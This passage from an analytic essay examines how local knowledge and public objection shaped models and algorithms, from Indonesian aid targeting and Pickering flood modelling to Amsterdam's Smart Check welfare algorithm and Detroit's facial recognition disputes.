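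The programme used the formula to choose recipients in 200 villages and required families to apply in another 200. The last 200 held meetings, where a facilitator displayed the names of the poorest households on an official register from 2008, enough to fill about 75 per cent of the places. Residents removed anyone who had moved away or didn't meet the programme's rules, suggested other families, and ranked them all. In 100 of these villages, they could also replace a household on the official list with one they thought was poorer. In the other 100, eligible households on the official list kept their places, and residents could fill only the remaining ones.

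Suppose a hamlet has eight aid places and six names on the official list. Residents believe two of the six families are comfortable, and they know four other families who are much worse off. If residents can add and remove names, all four families get a place. If they can only add names, two of the four get a place and the two comfortable families keep theirs.

Residents could override the formula's individual decisions by removing names, and the government did not check the villages' choices further. But residents could not change the formula's weights.

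Letting residents remove names as well as add them made little measurable difference. Recipients were slightly poorer and errors slightly fewer than in villages where residents could only add names, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The survey included only 154 recipients across the two groups, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Sumarto and colleagues also found a somewhat weaker link between poverty and selection where residents could only add names.

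Overall, the village meetings made more errors than the formula, mainly by including families above the poverty line. This was partly because they gave out more places. They selected 7.7 per cent of the surveyed households, compared with 4.3 per cent in the formula villages, and when a programme is only for the very poorest, many of the extra places will go to families just above the line. The recipients' average consumption did not differ significantly between the two methods. But when Sumarto and colleagues simulated a formula with the same number of places, the households the villages chose were about 10 per cent richer than those the formula chose.

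Community targeting was still more popular than the formula when the stakes were high, and did better on eight of ten measures of people's opinion. But unlike in the pilot, residents wanted to change about as many names on the final list as they did under the formula. The meetings cost the government about a tenth as much as the formula would have, but they took up more of residents' time, worth about $67,000 across 200 villages, compared with $9,000 under the formula.

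After the villages had finished choosing, the ministry found that it had money for more families. According to the 2014 report by Alatas and colleagues, it added households that had not been selected but were classed as very poor in the 2008 register. These could have included families that a meeting had just removed. As a result, 14 per cent of surveyed households in the meeting villages received the benefit, nearly twice the share on the villages' own lists. The researchers reasonably left the late additions out of their comparison of methods, but for anyone negotiating a power to remove names, it matters whether the operator can put them back.

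### Eight million households

In April 2020, early in the pandemic, the government needed to find people who needed help quickly, but its last full survey for the formula was from 2015. It let villages spend 25 to 30 per cent of their national grant on cash for poor households that had no other social assistance. Each village head appointed a committee of at least three people, which went from neighbourhood to neighbourhood drawing up a list. A public meeting with the elected village council then reviewed and certified the list. No outside facilitator took part. By November, over 8 million households had received about $150 each. The villages could help people the formula had missed, but they could not remove anyone from the existing programmes.

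Sumarto and colleagues compare the programmes by how much a household's odds of selection fall when its consumption doubles. The odds are the chance of selection divided by the chance of missing out, so a household with a 50 per cent chance of selection has odds of 1 to 1. Cutting those odds by 59 per cent leaves 0.41 to 1, a chance of 0.41 ÷ 1.41, or about 29 per cent.

| Programme | Fall in odds when consumption doubles | A 50% chance becomes | A 20% chance becomes |
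|---|---|---|---|
| $3 pilot | 59% | 29% | 9% |
| Trial, with power to add and remove | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| 2020 programme | 38% | 38% | 13% |
| 2020 programme and other aid combined | 56% | 31% | 10% |

All three programmes clearly favoured poorer households. The link between poverty and receiving aid was weakest in 2020, partly because many of the poorest households already had other aid and so weren't eligible. Counting that other aid makes the link about as strong as in the pilot, but the formula had helped to choose who got it, so the result isn't due to the villages' choices alone.

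No village used the formula in 2020, so Sumarto and colleagues again simulated one. The households the villages chose were about 13 per cent richer than those selected by the simulated formula. This probably exaggerates the villages' disadvantage, because the simulation used fresh data on people's possessions that the government did not have. It also measured households by their consumption in March 2020, although the programme was partly for people who had recently lost their income. Choosing a minibus driver who was comfortable in March but had no passengers in May would therefore count as a mistake.

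### Is a different choice an error?

These differences can reasonably be called errors, because the national government paid for the aid and wanted it to reach the households that consumed least. A couple who lose their place to a slightly better-off widow are still poor, even if their neighbours are satisfied with the list. A single national measure also treats people in different villages alike and protects people whom their neighbours dislike. The Indonesian studies found no sign of discrimination against ethnic minorities or people from other provinces, but villages elsewhere might discriminate.

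One defense of the villagers' choices is that consumption is itself a stand-in for hardship. Two households may spend the same amount this month, but the one with two healthy earners is more likely to cope next year. On this view, the villagers were correcting the measure of hardship. Alatas and colleagues thought the loss of accuracy was too small to make a strong case for overruling the villagers.

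Some economists try to settle the matter with marginal utility, which is how much a little more money improves a person's life. On one common assumption, marginal utility halves when consumption doubles, so an extra 10,000 rupiah does twice as much good for someone living on 200,000 a month as for someone living on 400,000. But an ordinary error rate gives the same weight to excluding a destitute family as to excluding one just below the line.

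Alatas and colleagues found that the average marginal utility of the pilot's recipients was the same under all three methods, including under assumptions that gave even more weight to the poorest. By this standard, the meetings' extra errors did almost no harm. But the calculation is based on consumption, so it treats a widow and a married couple with the same consumption per person as equally needy. It can show which errors matter most, but not whether the villagers were right about widows.

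Trachtman and Ligon (2025), in *Assessing Targeting Performance*, propose judging programmes by the marginal utility of expenditure, because they think standard consumption measures miss some of the losses from poverty. Applying this to LEAP, a Ghanaian anti-poverty programme, they find that community targeting may be more accurate than proxy-based methods. An article on the development research blog GlobalDev also reports that community and hybrid methods matched or outperformed proxy means tests on a similar measure. The Indonesian data provide some support too, since among households with the same total consumption, villages tended to choose those that spent more of their budget on food, a common sign of hardship.

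Marginal utility may not be the right standard either. Haushofer (2022) points out that the best way to distribute aid depends on how much people would benefit from it as well as how poor they are. A grant might do more for a family with land to farm than for a poorer family with none. A programme that aims for the largest gain could then pass over the people who are worst off, and many villagers would presumably object.

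In Indonesia, the evidence suggests that villages were less accurate than the formula mainly because they had a different objective, and to a lesser extent because people got tired. Whose objective should take priority is a political question, and letting villages answer it is worth the modest loss of three percentage points of accuracy.

### Weaker results elsewhere

Letting residents choose recipients reduced accuracy much more in southern Bangladesh. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of finding the poorest 21 per cent of households. The first was a proxy means test. The second used machine learning to predict consumption from 1,578 statistics about people's mobile phone use, such as how often they called, topped up their credit or moved around. In the third, 12 to 25 residents met in each of 180 neighbourhoods to identify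 the poorest households.

| Method | Share of the poorest households found | Correlation with consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 52% | 0.65 |
| Phone data | 32% | 0.23 |
| Community meeting | 26% | 0.15 |
| Random choice | 21% | 0.00 |

The meetings did little better than a lottery at identifying the households with the lowest consumption. Participants were looking for the lowest "socio-economic status" instead, and like the Indonesian villages they favoured widows and widowers. But their rankings matched households' own views of their wealth only slightly better than they matched consumption, so a different idea of poverty doesn't explain much of the result. When surveyors asked people in private to rate their neighbours, the ratings had a correlation of 0.32 with consumption, about twice that of the meetings' rankings, so some knowledge may have been lost in the group discussion.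 The proxy means test also had an advantage it wouldn't have in practice, because the researchers built and tested it on data from the same survey.

Results on popularity from a randomised comparison in Niger also differed from those in Indonesia. Non-recipients in Niger considered formulas more legitimate than community selection, which suffered from manipulation and poor information.

New evidence also weakens the usual argument for asking neighbours, which is that they notice when someone has just fallen ill or lost a job. Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo (2026, *How much do our neighbors really know*) asked people in Central Java to rank other members of their community, and found little evidence that neighbours' knowledge reflected temporary misfortunes any better. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a meeting to update an old register. It matters less for the pilot's main finding,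 because widowhood and family size are lasting conditions.

### Combining machine learning with a meeting

The charity GiveDirectly, which ran the Bangladesh programme, claims that its phone method "rivaled traditional surveys on accuracy". This overstates the result, which was 32 per cent for the phone method and 52 per cent for traditional surveys. The main advantage of phone data is that it is cheaper, because nobody has to visit each house. Aiken and colleagues estimate that it would be the best choice for up to 30 per cent of countries' social assistance programmes, mainly those with small budgets and many people to screen.

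A model that scores families using 1,578 phone statistics has the same target as the proxy means test but is harder to challenge. Neighbours can point out that a family's motorcycle is broken, but they can say little about the phone statistics, though they can still object that the wrong family is on the list.

Aiken and colleagues tested the phone model against the meetings. The Indonesian trial suggests combining them by showing residents the model's list for three quarters of the places and letting them add and remove names. After the hybrid failed, Alatas and colleagues had suggested something similar, in which the formula goes first and the community then adds very poor households that it missed. A trial of this design should give every method the same number of places and record the reason for each removal. It should also collect private rankings before the meeting, so researchers can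 tell whether the discussion improved on them.

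## How can local knowledge that is hard to write down reach a model?

Indonesian villagers knew things about their neighbours that the official formula left out, and they could say most of them at a meeting. Tacit knowledge is harder to pass on, because people use it in practice but cannot fully state it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His example was a familiar face, which we can pick out of a thousand others without being able to explain how.

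The political scientist James Scott applied a similar idea to government in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He used the Greek word *mētis* for practical know-how gained through long experience, such as that of a harbour pilot who takes over from a ship's captain near port. Officials have to simplify a forest or a village before they can count and manage it. Scott argued that their most ambitious schemes, such as Soviet collective farms, failed partly because they overrode the know-how that had kept things working.

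Some local knowledge is missing from official records but easy to state. A resident can tell a modeller that a farmer has altered a stretch of river, and the modeller can correct the model the same day. Other knowledge is tacit, such as a shepherd's sense of when to sell lambs. Because this is hard to put into words, it has to reach the model some other way, or the shepherd has to keep making the decision.

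### Sheep on radioactive grass

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the British uplands. Lamb from the Cumbrian hills contained 1,500 becquerels per kilogram (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), above the official limit of 1,000. The government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks (Nisbet 2026, *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*). Lambs excrete half their caesium about every 12 days, so three weeks should have reduced the level to about 450. The restrictions covered more than four million sheep at first, and the last restrictions ended 26 years later.

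The forecast failed because the lambs kept eating more caesium. Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) traces the mistake to research on alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that roots absorb little of it. Upland soil is mostly acid peat, where roots keep absorbing caesium. Farmers couldn't have corrected the mistake about soil chemistry, although some ecologists told Wynne that they had warned the government.

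The farmers did know how a hill farm works. Officials advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer, but there is very little of it, and one farmer said it would be "reduced to a desert in days". Scientists also fenced sheep into plots to test whether bentonite, a clay mineral, would bind the caesium. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

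Farmers learned this expertise by apprenticeship, and Wynne notes that it "was not codified anywhere". Nisbet lists some of the factors in deciding when to sell: price trends, pasture, disease, the condition of the ewes, how fast other lambs are fattening, and the farmer's need for cash. A form could record each of these, but not how a farmer weighs them on a given day. The restrictions required at least five days' notice of a sale, which left little room for that judgment.

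Much of Wynne's evidence comes from interviews with the farmers. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education review of a book that took his study as a model, called it "hardly surprising" that people interviewed after a local environmental problem distrusted experts. That is a fair point about the interviews, but the wrong forecast is on record, and according to Wynne the farmers gave their warning before the trial failed.

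During the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic in Cumbria, a person quoted in *The Health and Social Consequences of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic* recalled, officials searched by helicopter in May for half a million sheep that did not exist. They were relying on figures from June two years earlier, a month when there would have been many more sheep on the farms.

### Ways into a model, and what each one loses

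| Route | What local people do | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Judging cases | Say which of two homes or households should come first | Their reasons, and anything the description omits |
| Correcting outputs | Point out results that are wrong | Why they are wrong, and errors nobody present has noticed |
| Mapping | Draw past floods, paths or hunting grounds | Change over time, and places people prefer to keep secret |
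| Role-play | Act out their decisions in a game | Real stakes, and choices the game doesn't offer |
| Choosing what to measure | Name the signs that matter | Signs that no instrument can record |
| Keeping the decision local | Use their own judgment on the day | Everything, when that person leaves, because none of it enters the model |

Having people judge cases comes closest to capturing tacit knowledge, because a model can learn from their choices without anyone stating a rule. Volunteers at the Pittsburgh food charity judged cases this way, but a driver who knew that one pantry's manager could always find a use for odd loads had no way to add that knowledge.

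Researchers showed residents of three British cities maps from an air-pollution model, and the residents corrected them. Landström, Whatmore and colleagues (2011) cite this in *Coproducing flood risk knowledge* as evidence that people's experience can improve understanding of a problem even if they do no modelling. However, a modeller may fix only the street that residents complained about and leave the same fault everywhere else.

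Role-play can bring out habits that people wouldn't think to mention. In the mountains of northern Vietnam, researchers combined a game with maps and an agent-based model to study how farmers' land use was changing. Players risk only tokens, though, so they may be bolder or more generous than they would be with their own fields.

### A flood model that residents redirected

Pickering, a market town in North Yorkshire, has flooded for centuries. In 2001 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, applied to build flood walls along the stream through the town, but the plan was too expensive. *Doing flood risk science differently* (Lane, Odoni and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment there that changed the scientists' role. The scientists advertised for anyone interested in flooding, and eight local people joined them for a year as the Ryedale Flood Research Group.

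The modellers arrived with a program called CRUM2D, planning to use it to study how land management affects runoff. At the second meeting, residents corrected the agency's flood maps from memory and marked places where they would try to hold water back, without worrying about cost. Many of their ideas involved bunds, low upstream dams that let the normal flow through an opening and hold back the excess. CRUM2D couldn't represent bunds. The modellers had a simple teaching tool that dropped an inch of rain on a soaked landscape and traced where the water went, so they developed it into a "bund model" and stopped using CRUM2D.

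At the third meeting, the group used laptops to place bunds and discussed obstacles such as a railway line. Later, old reports by consultants made the modellers doubt their figure for the size of the 2007 flood. Residents settled the matter because they knew how a farmer had altered the stretch of river the estimates came from. Local knowledge therefore changed the question the model was used to answer and the evidence for one of its key numbers.

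Ryedale Flood Research Group's *Making Space for People* (2008) puts the cost of the research at under £110,000, compared with the more than £750,000 that the local press said others had spent exploring options for the town. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the group did not have to design something an agency could build. Its model also hadn't passed the usual scientific checks when the group presented it to the public.

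Later work kept the idea of storing water upstream but changed its form. Odoni and Lane (2010) built another model to find the best places for woodland and small wooden dams, because a barrier in the wrong place can make flooding worse downstream. The Environment Agency's *Slowing the flow* (2015) reports that these measures would not have been enough on their own. The agency and its partners considered many small ponds but chose one large engineered storage area. Nisbet, Roe and colleagues (2015), in *Slowing the Flow at Pickering*, give its capacity as 120,000 cubic metres, compared with roughly 9,000 for all the woodland, moorland and farm measures on the same stream. They expected the whole scheme to cut the town's annual chance of flooding from 25 per cent to 4 per cent or less.

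The scheme's first big test came on Boxing Day 2015. Forest Research's *Slowing the Flow at Pickering* estimates that it lowered the flood peak by 15 to 20 per cent and kept water out of a few homes and a museum. About half of the reduction came from the land measures, although they store far less water than the rest of the scheme, presumably because they also slow the water down. The partnership that ran the scheme did this analysis, and it had to estimate what would have happened without the scheme.

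It is also unclear how much credit the residents deserve. PreventionWeb's *Bridging the gap between flood science and communities* presents the scheme as an outcome of the group's work. But the scheme was one of three pilots the government funded after a national review of the 2007 floods called for more natural measures, so Pickering might have got something similar without the group. The group's contribution was probably to get the town past a stalled argument about walls.

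Results elsewhere are more mixed. Krueger, Inman and Chilvers (2014), in *Learning outcomes from participatory modelling*, interviewed people who had helped model water pollution in the Tamar catchment in south-west England. Participants had supplied better data and felt more ownership of the result. But the interviews also suggested that the process lacked fairness, and interviewees' answers conflicted on how closely participants had examined the model.

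### Refugee camps, geese and a new measure for lamb

Rianne Dekker and colleagues followed the development of an algorithm that estimates how many people live in a refugee camp, so that aid organisations know what supplies to send. According to The Living Library's summary of their paper, *Co-designing algorithms for governance*, knowledge from the field changed how the tool's makers chose and prepared the data, trained the algorithm, processed its results and put it into use. This knowledge influenced which data sources they relied on and helped to avoid reinforcing biases. The tool's users could still use their own discretion when interpreting its estimates. Nobody yet knows whether camps were better supplied as a result. Families in the camps are affected by the tool but don't use it themselves, so they depend on the discretion of those who do.

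In Kakadu National Park in northern Australia, Aboriginal traditional owners helped decide what an AI system should look for. They worked with CSIRO, the national science agency, and Microsoft on software that analyses drone photographs of a floodplain. Para grass, an introduced weed, had choked wetlands where magpie geese feed. The traditional owners treated the geese and the grass as signs of the land's health, and had a say in where drones could fly. The software mapped the grass and counted the geese so rangers could see whether their weed control was working.

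The project reported that geese returned in large numbers after rangers cleared the grass. This is good for the wetland, but it doesn't show that rangers made better decisions with the software than they would have without it. Many traditional owners also believe a place's health depends partly on whether the right people are looking after it, which a drone can't record.

Local people don't always think to question the measure. In the British hills, relations improved once farmers began helping the monitoring teams and discussing the readings with them. The farmers saw how uncertain the readings were. One told Wynne that 13 or 14 of his sheep had failed a check, but only three failed when the monitor repeated it. In 1997 farmers and other interested groups considered and rejected alternatives to the restrictions, such as clean feed or pills to block caesium. According to Nisbet, for about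 20 years the people in these discussions strongly favoured carrying on as before.

The change came from international guidance in 2007 and 2009, which recommended judging long-term risk by the dose a person receives, not by the concentration in the meat. By the standard adult conversion, a kilogram of lamb exactly at the limit gives a dose of about 0.013 millisieverts, so a person would have to eat about 77 kilograms in a year to reach the usual reference level of 1 millisievert. New surveys found that the people who ate the most lamb received 0.21 millisieverts a year or less. The Food Standards Agency concluded that the controls were out of proportion to the risk and lifted them in June 2012. The farmers' knowledge could have made the old limit much easier to live with, but the restrictions ended because the risk was measured differently.

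### Does turning knowledge into data strengthen the agency?

The anthropologist Paul Nadasdy, who did fieldwork with the Kluane First Nation in Canada's Yukon in the 1990s, thinks that turning Indigenous knowledge into data for co-management can do harm. He describes a committee on the decline of wild sheep. Kluane hunters objected to the shooting of old rams with fully curled horns, because younger rams learn from them how to behave and survive. Biologists could use the hunters' sightings, which came with numbers, places and dates, but not their point about what old rams teach, because hunting policy treated those rams as the animals a herd could most easily spare.

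In "The Politics of TEK" (traditional ecological knowledge), published in 1999, Nadasdy argues that officials keep the parts of a hunter's account that fit their reports and drop the relationships and duties towards animals that give those parts their meaning. Hunters who want a hearing learn to talk like biologists. The agency still makes the decision, but can now claim that it has included local knowledge. In his view, integrating local knowledge was supposed to share control with hunters but extends the state's control over them.

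Defenders of integration accept that this can happen but think it is avoidable. The geographer Peter Usher proposed in 2000 that assessors separate factual observations from values and beliefs. They could then check the observations against other evidence and would have to treat the values as openly political.

Alaska's bowhead whale count is the best example in favour of local knowledge. In 1977 the International Whaling Commission moved to ban the Indigenous hunt because scientists thought perhaps 600 to 2,000 whales were left. Iñupiat hunters replied that people counting from the edge of the ice missed whales that swam under it or passed far offshore. Researchers then listened with underwater microphones and found the hunters were right. Estimates rose to several thousand, and the hunt continued under a quota.

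This shows that integration can weaken an agency's position, but the whalers had unusual advantages. Their local government had oil revenue and paid for much of the research, and their claim was about something scientists could count. Claims about teaching are harder to test. In 2018 biologists reported in *Science* that bighorn sheep that had been moved to unfamiliar land took decades to learn to migrate, and apparently learned from one another. The study doesn't prove that old rams are the teachers, but the committee had less reason to dismiss the idea than it seemed at the time.

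### Keeping control of what people have shared

An accurate model can still harm the people who contributed to it. Poachers can use a map of spawning grounds. Tenants might tell the housing office which flats are overcrowded so that the repair queue can account for damp, then find that the office uses the list to enforce occupancy limits.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019 to address this kind of problem. Authority to control is the most demanding, because it gives a people a continuing say over data about them, while a consent form lets them decide only once.

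In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, asked people to read sentences aloud. It collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days and used the recordings to build software that transcribes Māori. The station considers itself a guardian of the data rather than its owner. It has refused to hand the recordings to large companies, and its licence requires that uses benefit Māori people.

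But a licence only protects recordings that the station controls. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech model on audio from the internet that included more than a thousand hours of Māori. Withdrawing consent later is also difficult, because deleting a recording from an archive doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Before sharing anything, a community would do better to agree on who may use the data, for what purposes, and whether the operator must retrain the model if the community withdraws.

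### When local knowledge is wrong

Many Cumbrian farmers believed that their caesium came from Sellafield, a nuclear site on the coast below the hills, not Chernobyl. Their reasons were that the last restricted area formed a crescent around the site and that the authorities had been secretive about a reactor fire there in 1957. Scientists replied that the two sources had different ratios of caesium isotopes. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield.

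Measurements showed that both sides were partly wrong. Mixing equal amounts of caesium-137 from the two sources would give 200 parts to 60, or about 3.3 to 1, so a ratio between those of the two sources indicates a mixture. Wynne reports that scientists later attributed only about half of the caesium to Chernobyl and the rest to other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. A survey of the high hills before 1986 could have settled the argument much sooner, but when the farmers asked for one, the ministry had none to show them.

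Residents of Pickering may have made a similar mistake about their own scheme. Many believed the early measures had prevented a flood in November 2012, before the large storage area existed. Nisbet and colleagues analysed the river data and could not tell whether the measures had done so.

A project could test whether local input improves a model by setting some cases aside before anyone contributes. Suppose the housing office's software grades defects as urgent or not urgent. A surveyor inspects 40 homes and grades them independently, and neither the modellers nor the tenants see the results. The old model agrees with the surveyor on 24 homes. The tenants then explain, among other things, that the north-facing flats on one estate get damp every November, and the modellers revise the software. The new version agrees with the surveyor on 31, correcting nine mistakes and making two new ones.

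Forty homes are barely enough to show an improvement, even one that looks this clear. If the changes were no better than coin tosses, a split at least as uneven as nine to two, in either direction, would still happen about 6.5 per cent of the time. Any revision may also improve a model, so another team should spend the same time revising the old version without the tenants. Rare events make the test harder. Odoni and Lane calibrated their Pickering model on two floods, so setting one aside for testing would have left only one for calibration.

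The test also works only for facts. If tenants persuade the office that mould in a child's bedroom should come before a broken boiler, the new grades will agree less with the surveyor's. Indonesian villages similarly moved away from measured consumption when they favoured widows. Before the test, the tenants and the modellers should record which changes correct a fact and which change a priority, and use the surveyor's grades to judge only the corrections.

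## What happened when affected people objected to an AI system?

When an agency invites people to help with a model, some of them decide that nobody should use it. The project team can remove a variable at their request, but it rarely has the authority or the desire to cancel the project. In Amsterdam, Detroit and Oakland, residents who objected to an AI system could advise, testify or sue, but politicians kept the final decision. The residents won changes to the systems, or to the rules for buying them, more often than they stopped a system.

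### Amsterdam's welfare check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and refers anything suspicious to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced. An investigation may delay payment, and more than half find nothing wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, follows the city's attempt to improve this process with Smart Check, a model meant to take over the caseworker's initial review.

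Work on the model began in 2019. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find a real problem in a larger share of them, and hoped to save €2.4 million a year. The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. It had been trained on 3,400 past investigations to identify which characteristics tended to go with a problem. A score above 0.56 sent the application for investigation. *Researchworthiness*, the model's official entry in the Algorithm Register, notes that staff then checked whether the case needed investigating, and that a person made the final decision.

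The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included benefit recipients and their advocates, could advise the city but not block anything. Officials first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalls that members wanted to know "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" After hearing their comments, the city reduced the number of variables, removing some that could cause bias, such as age. The members remained unconvinced after two more meetings. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued", but the city went ahead with it.

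### Was the 3 per cent argument right?

The council argued in its letter that the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3 per cent of applications are fraudulent. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 people apply at that fraud rate, and the model catches 80 per cent of the fraud but also flags 10 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 24 fraudulent applications and 97 legitimate ones.

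| | Fraudulent | Not fraudulent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the model | 24 | 97 | 121 |

Of the 121 people flagged, 97, or four in five, have committed no fraud. For at least half of the flags to be right, the model could wrongly flag no more than 24 of the 970 innocent people, or about 2.5 per cent.

But Smart Check was designed to flag "investigation worthy" applications, which included those with serious mistakes as well as fraud. If 100 of the 1,000 applications fell into that category, a model with the same accuracy would flag 170 people, 90 of them wrongly, which is more than half but well below four in five.

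A low fraud rate is a problem for caseworkers too. They flagged about 70 in every 1,000 people, so even if they caught all 30 fraudulent applicants, the other 40 people they flagged would be innocent of fraud. The council's figure is therefore a good reason to be careful about investigations, whoever starts them. It counts against the model in particular only if the model needlessly sends more people to investigators than the caseworkers did, which it apparently did in the pilot.

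### A bias that changed direction

In May 2022, two months after the letter, Amsterdam's analysts tested the model on recent applications without affecting the applicants. They also checked the caseworkers' decisions for bias, which agencies rarely do. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports the results of an audit covering these tests and the later pilot.

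| Who or what did the screening | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, in tests | Men and non-Dutch nationals; people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one |
| Corrected model, in tests | Men; the gap by nationality had mostly gone |
| Corrected model, in the 2023 pilot | Women (22 per cent more often than men) and Dutch nationals |

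The analysts tried to correct the first model by reweighting the past cases used to train it. They gave less weight to cases in which someone with a non-Western nationality had needed investigating, and more weight to similar cases involving a Western nationality. They did the opposite for cases that had not needed investigating. This worked in tests, but the bias reversed when the city used the model on new applications, and it isn't clear why.

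The model flagged too many people, probably because its threshold of 0.56, which the city could have raised, was too low. More than half of the cases it was trained on had needed investigating, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants.

Which group the model seemed biased against also depended on how the city measured fairness. In one test, the first model wrongly flagged 13.7 per cent of all Dutch applicants and 17.7 per cent of all non-Dutch applicants, which looks like bias against the non-Dutch. But 39.6 per cent of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33.3 per cent of those on non-Dutch applicants, which looks like bias against the Dutch. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly.

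That choice was reasonable, but it was also a decision about what the city owes applicants. The Participation Council had stopped taking part before the first test results came in, so it did not help decide how to respond to them. The council made its position clear by leaving, but it gave up whatever influence it still had over the details.

### Why the city stopped

The pilot ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It led to more investigations than before and was hardly any better at finding the applications that needed one. Some of the team wanted about another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultants Deloitte.

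Open Research Amsterdam, a site where the city shares its research, gives a different account. It describes the pilot's results as positive and attributes its end to the elected city council, whose concerns reflected those of the Participation Council. This account is hard to reconcile with the audit and conflicts with Groot Wassink's own explanation that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias".

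The objectors may still have had some indirect influence. Groot Wassink said that other parties would rightly have criticised him, and Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* mentions growing political pressure. Without critics watching for bias, the city might have found a bad result easier to accept. But it carried on for 20 months after the Participation Council told it to stop, and gave up only when the pilot failed. Elected councillors had little chance to step in sooner, because officials told them about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

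Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that by ending it, the city also chose to return to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Van der Vliet agrees that the old system discriminated and says the council had always pointed this out. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

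This is a strong argument against the view that stopping the model made the screening fair, but a weak one for keeping the model. In the pilot, the model was biased against women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers had been, and it sent more people to investigators, so applicants were probably no worse off without it.

Van der Vliet and other advocates also wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living and the paperwork that recipients face whenever their circumstances change. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. The team had a fraud-screening model to finish and could do little with these requests for a different objective.

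Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. But the council's distrust was not unusual. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which benefit recipients were wary of AI in welfare decisions, while other people overestimated how much recipients trusted it, even when the researchers paid them to guess accurately. A hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly, so being able to challenge individual decisions would not have resolved many recipients' objections.

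### Detroit's police and facial recognition

Detroit's police use facial recognition with Project Green Light, a network of cameras at local businesses. Pandey and Saxena (2026) report in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that the city signed the contract for the software in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Residents could later speak at council hearings, but only the council could refuse to renew the contract.

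By 2020 a coalition of civil rights groups had been campaigning against the software for some time. In September of that year, Tawana Petty, one of the organisers, told the council that the technology was racially biased, and that mostly white cities were banning it while Detroit, where most people are Black, used it on its residents. The council renewed the contract.

Councilman James Tate defended the renewal on behalf of crime victims, who he said wanted "any and all tools that are possibly available" to bring about justice. Victims have a claim to be heard here. A woman whose son has been shot did not choose the software either, and whether the police find the gunman may depend on it. In Detroit she is also likely to be Black, so the dispute was partly between people from the same neighbourhoods. But the fact that victims want the software doesn't show that it helps them. To judge that,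 the council would have needed to know how many cases a match had helped solve that the police would not otherwise have solved, and how often a match pointed to the wrong person.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on suspicion of stealing watches after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to footage of someone else. Williams sued, and a 2024 settlement bars the police from arresting anyone on the basis of a facial recognition match alone. Years of testimony at hearings had not produced a binding limit on how police use the software.

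The campaigners got a new law in 2021, when the council passed the Community Input Over Government Surveillance ordinance. It requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police deploy any new surveillance technology, but it did not in itself end the use of facial recognition. It also exempts "exigent circumstances", meaning emergencies. According to Pandey and Saxena, the police decide what counts as an emergency, and the council approves the use in closed session. Petty called this a "predictable slippery slope", because the police could ask for one extension after another. After years of campaigning, she described herself as "beyond exhausted".

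Some exception is reasonable, since police looking for a kidnapped child can't wait for a public hearing. But this one lets the department that the law is supposed to restrain decide what counts as an emergency. Fisheries managers have a similar problem with "exceptional circumstances", but the herring rule at least lists when the council may revise the formula. Detroit could list its emergencies in the same way, and let each approval expire after 30 days unless the city council renews it in public.

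### Oakland's privacy commission

Campaigners in Oakland won a role in reviewing surveillance technology before the city buys it. After protests against the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance hub planned with the city's port, the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. Under a later ordinance, amended in 2021, the city council must consider the commission's advice before approving surveillance technology. It must also find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are protected.

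Pandey and Saxena describe Oakland's arrangement as a binding power to say no, and contrast it with Allegheny County, where officials held meetings about a child-welfare tool but no law made the county wait for the public's view. Oakland's power does bind the police, but it belongs to the city council. The commission is in roughly the same position as Nunavut's wildlife board in the turbot dispute, where the minister had to consider the board's advice but could then reject it.

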